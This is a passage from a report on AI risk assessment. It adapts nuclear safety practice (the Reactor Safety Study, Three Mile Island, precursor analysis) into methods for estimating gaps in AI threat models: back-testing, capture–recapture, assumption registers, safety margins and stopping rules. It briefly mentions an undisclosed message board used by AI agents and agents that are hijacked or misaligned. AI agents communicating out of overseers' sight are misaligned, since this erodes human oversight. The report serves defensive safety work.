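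This routine won't reveal a connection that nobody knows about, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. To find one, the company has to compare the diagram with the running system, using network logs, account permissions and the record of who approved past releases. It could also ask a second team to draw its own diagram without seeing the first. Any component that appears in only one diagram needs an explanation, and the overlap between the two can help estimate how many components both teams missed.

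Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts that the system's designers have some control over. That helps in deciding what to fix, but it is too narrow for deciding what to consider. The payroll company doesn't control the people who maintain its packages, but it can limit which packages the agent installs. STPA allows for this by having analysts assume the worst about whatever lies outside the boundary, but they can do so only for things they remember are there.

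The company should also have the diagram drawn by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly aligned incentives among assessors could seriously degrade an assessment. The analysts should still interview the release manager, who knows the process well.

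## How to estimate what is still missing

When a search for missing causes ends, someone must judge how much it left out. US nuclear regulators have faced this problem since the 1970s, when reviewers concluded that nobody can prove a list of possible accidents complete. An AI developer can still roughly estimate the gaps in three ways: comparing its threat model with later incidents, comparing two teams' lists of hazards, and keeping a register of everything the assessment holds fixed.

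### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, calculated this with fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding the chances of all the sequences that end in a melted core gives the total. The team could analyse only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so the accuracy of the total depended on which ones they chose.

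In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that event trees can never be mathematically complete. They thought it more useful to ask whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

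By that standard, the study seemed to have done fairly well. In three years, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the total. Some reviewers inferred that missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation would probably have revealed anything much worse. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a machine as complex as a reactor. Some of the group also admitted to a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

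The reviewers couldn't tell whether the final figure was too high or too low. The study left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which pushed the figure up, but it may have underestimated failures with a shared cause. The reviewers were sure only that the margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. One reason was that the team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident in the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figure was at worst too low by a factor of less than four, and that it was more likely too high.

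### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, less than seven months after the review, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Ambiguous instruments misled the operators, who switched off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

The accident partly vindicated Rasmussen's team. Earlier safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the team had shown that small leaks mattered too. It had also predicted that the containment building would hold after severe core damage, and very little radiation escaped. But as the NRC acknowledges in a history of the study, the analysis had no sequence in which operators misread a meter and so turn off the pumps they need. The comparison isn't exact, because the team had analysed a pressurised-water reactor of a different design.

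One accident is weak evidence on whether 1 in 20,000 was the right figure. Near misses provide more data, and after the accident the NRC began to analyse them systematically, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the first results. Staff went through about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 "precursors", events that could have led to core damage if something else had also failed. They estimated how likely core damage had been in each case and used these estimates to calculate an overall rate of about 1 in 430 per reactor-year, which is 46 times the study's figure.

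The true gap was probably smaller. The NRC's early models were crude, and they counted core damage at Three Mile Island as certain, although the valve might have closed. The method also can't distinguish causes Rasmussen's team omitted from causes the team listed with the wrong probability. Even so, a factor of 46 is far outside the study's margin of error. For 1980 and 1981, when plants were making changes in response to the accident, the estimated rate fell to about 1 in 6,000.

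The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised in 2017) distinguishes three types of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, which are uncertainty about input values, uncertainty about the model, and completeness uncertainty. In a 2008 notice about the draft, the NRC said that an analysis can be incomplete because it omits factors that analysts know about but have no agreed way to model, or phenomena that nobody has recognised. Because no calculation can include unrecognised phenomena, the guidance relies partly on monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that plants can notice and deal with a missing cause before it leads to an accident.

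### Back-testing

To back-test a threat model, a reviewer collects incidents that happened after the developer finished it, writes down the sequence of events in each, and checks whether the threat model has terms for every step. The result is the share of incidents that someone could have described in advance using those terms. For an AI threat model from early 2026, the incidents should include the Hugging Face breach and the Binance theft.

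The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models failed to capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010, according to an NRC paper that *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites. Those models had been developed over decades, so an AI developer's first attempt may well miss a larger share.

Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents and its threat model can represent 14 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the developer should report the counts as well as the percentage. It should also describe the six incidents the model can't represent, because they show what to add to it.

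The share of incidents that fit an assessment can differ from the share of the risk it covers. Wheatley and colleagues find that the precursor record supports current estimates for US plants, which put core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, even though the models missed 30% of precursors. This is somewhat reassuring, but their check assumes that the precursor analysis is complete, and it may not fully capture rare, extreme accidents. Worldwide, commercial reactors had five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, compared with the 1.5 expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Three of the five happened at Fukushima in 2011 after a single tsunami, so one cause can matter more than dozens of minor omissions.

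#### Hindsight

Whether the 1975 study included the Three Mile Island accident depends on how closely a reviewer requires an entry to match the event. The study lists a small leak that damages the core, but not operators turning off the pumps. Loose matching favors vague threat models most, because an entry such as "someone misuses the model" fits almost any attack.

The NRC has to avoid a similar problem when it identifies precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that if the agency could combine a fault with any imaginable second failure, a burnt-out light bulb in an office would count as a precursor.

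A reasonable rule is that an incident fits the threat model only if the model's description would have pointed to a safeguard that could have stopped it. The description "small leak" would have led a plant to check its pumps, but not to train operators to leave them running. Reviewers should choose the rule and the source of incidents before they look at any cases. It also helps if they had no part in writing the threat model.

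#### Reporting bias

US law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function, and NRC inspectors work at every plant, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers have no comparable system. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers highlight successes and not failures. Incident databases often record that something happened but not which tools or AI abilities were involved. The usual public lists of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it.

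These gaps can bias a back-test in either direction. If companies keep internal accidents secret, a threat model that ignores internal use will look better than it is. If journalists prefer strange incidents to routine fraud, the same model may look worse than it is. A developer can partly correct for this by back-testing against its own unpublished near misses separately from public cases. To help companies share incident data with each other, workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith and a neutral body like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. That system was set up because airlines hesitated to give data directly to regulators.

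Incidents with too little detail need their own category. In 1990 the NRC identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. A back-test that left out such cases without recording them would cover only about a third of the relevant events. By 1997 the NRC had more detailed models and set aside none, though it had also changed how it selected events.

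### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. The same arithmetic works when two teams search for hazards separately.

Say one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hazards, the total is:

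40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 hazards, so an estimated 42 are missing. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. A standard correction for small samples gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total number of hazards, so about 7 to 72 are missing.

#### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose there really are 100 hazards, and the teams' average results look like this:

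| Hazards | Number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 40 | 28 | 24 | 16.8 |
| Obscure | 60 | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The teams still list 40 and 30 hazards, but now they have 18 in common. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 18 ≈ 67. Together they have found 52, so they would conclude that about 15 are missing when the true number is 48. If there were another 100 hazards that nobody on either team knew enough to imagine, the estimate would still be 67.

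The estimate can also be too high. If the teams in the first example worded four shared hazards so differently that nobody matched them, the overlap would drop from 12 to 8 and the estimate would rise to 150. Someone therefore needs to decide in advance how similar two entries must be to count as the same hazard.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied it to software design reviews. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Lionel Briand and colleagues tested several versions on real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand's team recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

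For the collision-avoidance study in the previous section, the formula estimates a total of 22 × 21 / 13 ≈ 36 hazards, only six more than the 30 on the STPA and FMEA lists combined. An analyst could not have told from that small difference that both lists left out human error.

Jackson and colleagues propose that assessors use several risk models instead of one. They argue that if models with different assumptions give similar results, assessors should be more confident in those results. This is true unless all the models leave out the same cause.

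Low overlap is more informative than high overlap, so capture–recapture is better at showing that a search should continue than that it can stop. If two competent teams listed 40 and 30 hazards with only three in common, the estimated total would be 400. Even if that estimate had a large error, the search would clearly be far from finished.

### An assumption register

An assumption register lists every value that the assessment holds fixed. Each entry has an owner, a test of whether the assumption is true, and an event that reopens the question. A developer's register might include these entries:

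| Fixed value | Owner | Test | Reopen when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One scaffold, with 1 million tokens per task | Head of evaluations | Rerun the hardest tasks with a second scaffold and ten times the budget | A public scaffold beats the tested one by 10 points |
| Ten tools, at the versions used in March | Security engineer | Compare the list with the agent's live permissions | Anyone adds or updates a tool |
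| Nobody retrains the model | Head of the fine-tuning service | Repeat the safety tests on retrained copies | The company offers a new way to retrain it |
| Attackers use no other model | Misuse team | Pair the model with the best one that doesn't refuse | A stronger model of that kind comes out |
| Test environments have no internet access | Infrastructure lead | Try to reach an outside address every week | Monitoring shows unexpected traffic |
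| Staff complete all 3,000 planned test runs | Someone outside the launch team | Compare completed runs with the plan | The launch date moves |

Jackson and colleagues propose a similar system, in which developers also record the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it. Threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how customers use a model could then show which assumptions are no longer true. Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that important new evidence should trigger updates, not just a fixed schedule. A schedule can be too slow when the technology changes quickly and wasteful when nothing has changed.

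The register works only if its owners can see the relevant information and have the authority to act on it. For example, an infrastructure lead who gets the traffic alert also needs the authority to stop the tests.

#### Assumptions about pairs

Checking entries one at a time misses the connections between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection.

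As with the two pumps that shared poor maintenance, ignoring such a link distorts the estimate. When an attack needs both abilities and each has a 20% chance of being good enough, the attack succeeds 4% of the time if the abilities are independent, but 20% of the time if one underlying skill determines both.

Estimating all 45 correlations could add more guesswork than it removes. It takes less work to put "these two steps are independent" in the register and test the most important pairs, perhaps by checking whether models that do well on one step also do well on the other.

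#### Which entries to test first

Assessors can set priorities with sensitivity analysis, changing one value at a time to see how much the final estimate moves. If a tenfold change in the token budget barely affects the result, they can leave that entry for later. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

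Neither step can validate the whole estimate, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened and, as the paper acknowledges, waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Sensitivity analysis also can't vary something that isn't in the model, so a register deals mainly with fixed variables. Back-tests and comparisons between teams can reveal absent variables, which the developer can then add to the register.

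### When to stop

These checks give assessors more to do. The risk analysis for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events, including aircraft crashes and a solar storm, and has more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the plant, think that only highly specialised experts can attempt to fully understand such models, and that the models' size makes them hard to modernise.

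AI products change much more often than nuclear plants do, so an analysis of that size would be out of date before anyone finished it. Participants in the workshop also worried that AI risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks, and that extra detail based on poor data creates a false sense of accuracy. A team with 100 scenarios may also think less carefully about the five most dangerous ones.

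This is a strong objection to modelling every cause in detail, but a weak one to listing them. An *explicit exclusion* can be one sentence, such as "we did not assess agents that communicate with each other". Readers then know what the estimate leaves out and can challenge the decision.

The exclusion has to appear wherever the number does, though. Rasmussen's team did not claim to have carefully analysed more than two reactors. But most policymakers and members of the public read only the executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues criticised for not emphasising the uncertainties enough. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary. Stating an exclusion also doesn't reduce the risk, and nobody can write one for a cause they haven't thought of.

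*Safety margins* can help with unknown causes. A developer might triple its risk estimate before comparing it with the limit, or set its alert threshold well below the dangerous level. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. In the worked example at the start of this report, the missing cause made the true risk more than seven times the reported one, so tripling would not have been enough. Multiplying also makes little difference when the reported risk is close to zero. Back-tests give some guidance on size, since a developer whose threat model missed six of 20 incidents needs a larger margin than one whose threat model missed one.

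Extra barriers are often a better form of margin than a multiplier. The NRC's 1995 policy requires analysts to use risk assessment alongside "defense-in-depth", the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails. For example, a limit on what an agent's account can do works whether the agent is hijacked, misaligned or mistaken. But too much margin delays or blocks models that would have been safe.

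A *stopping rule* limits the work, and the NRC uses several. In fiscal year 2013 it started with 458 candidate events, dropped 334 at the first screening and ended with 17 precursors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* reports that in 2006 the agency stopped sending less serious cases for formal outside review. The agency also decided against evaluating its risk models further because it considered this neither cost-effective nor necessary.

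AI assessors have no agreed rule of this kind. Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria exist for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where the categories of attack are fairly well established. The factor of two that Lewis and colleagues used is a reasonable starting point. A developer could stop searching after two consecutive rounds, the second done by new people, find nothing that would double the estimated risk or change the release decision.

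The weakness of such a rule is that assessors must use their existing model to judge whether a new cause matters. They may dismiss an event as harmless because the model contains no path from it to harm. If they kept a list of dismissed events and their reasons for dismissing them, someone else could re-examine a random sample.

When to stop searching also depends on the decision. A partial estimate can still help compare safeguards, so a team choosing whether to fund better monitoring or better filters can stop fairly soon. A company that wants to claim its model's total risk is below some limit has to search much longer and add a margin for the causes it still hasn't found.
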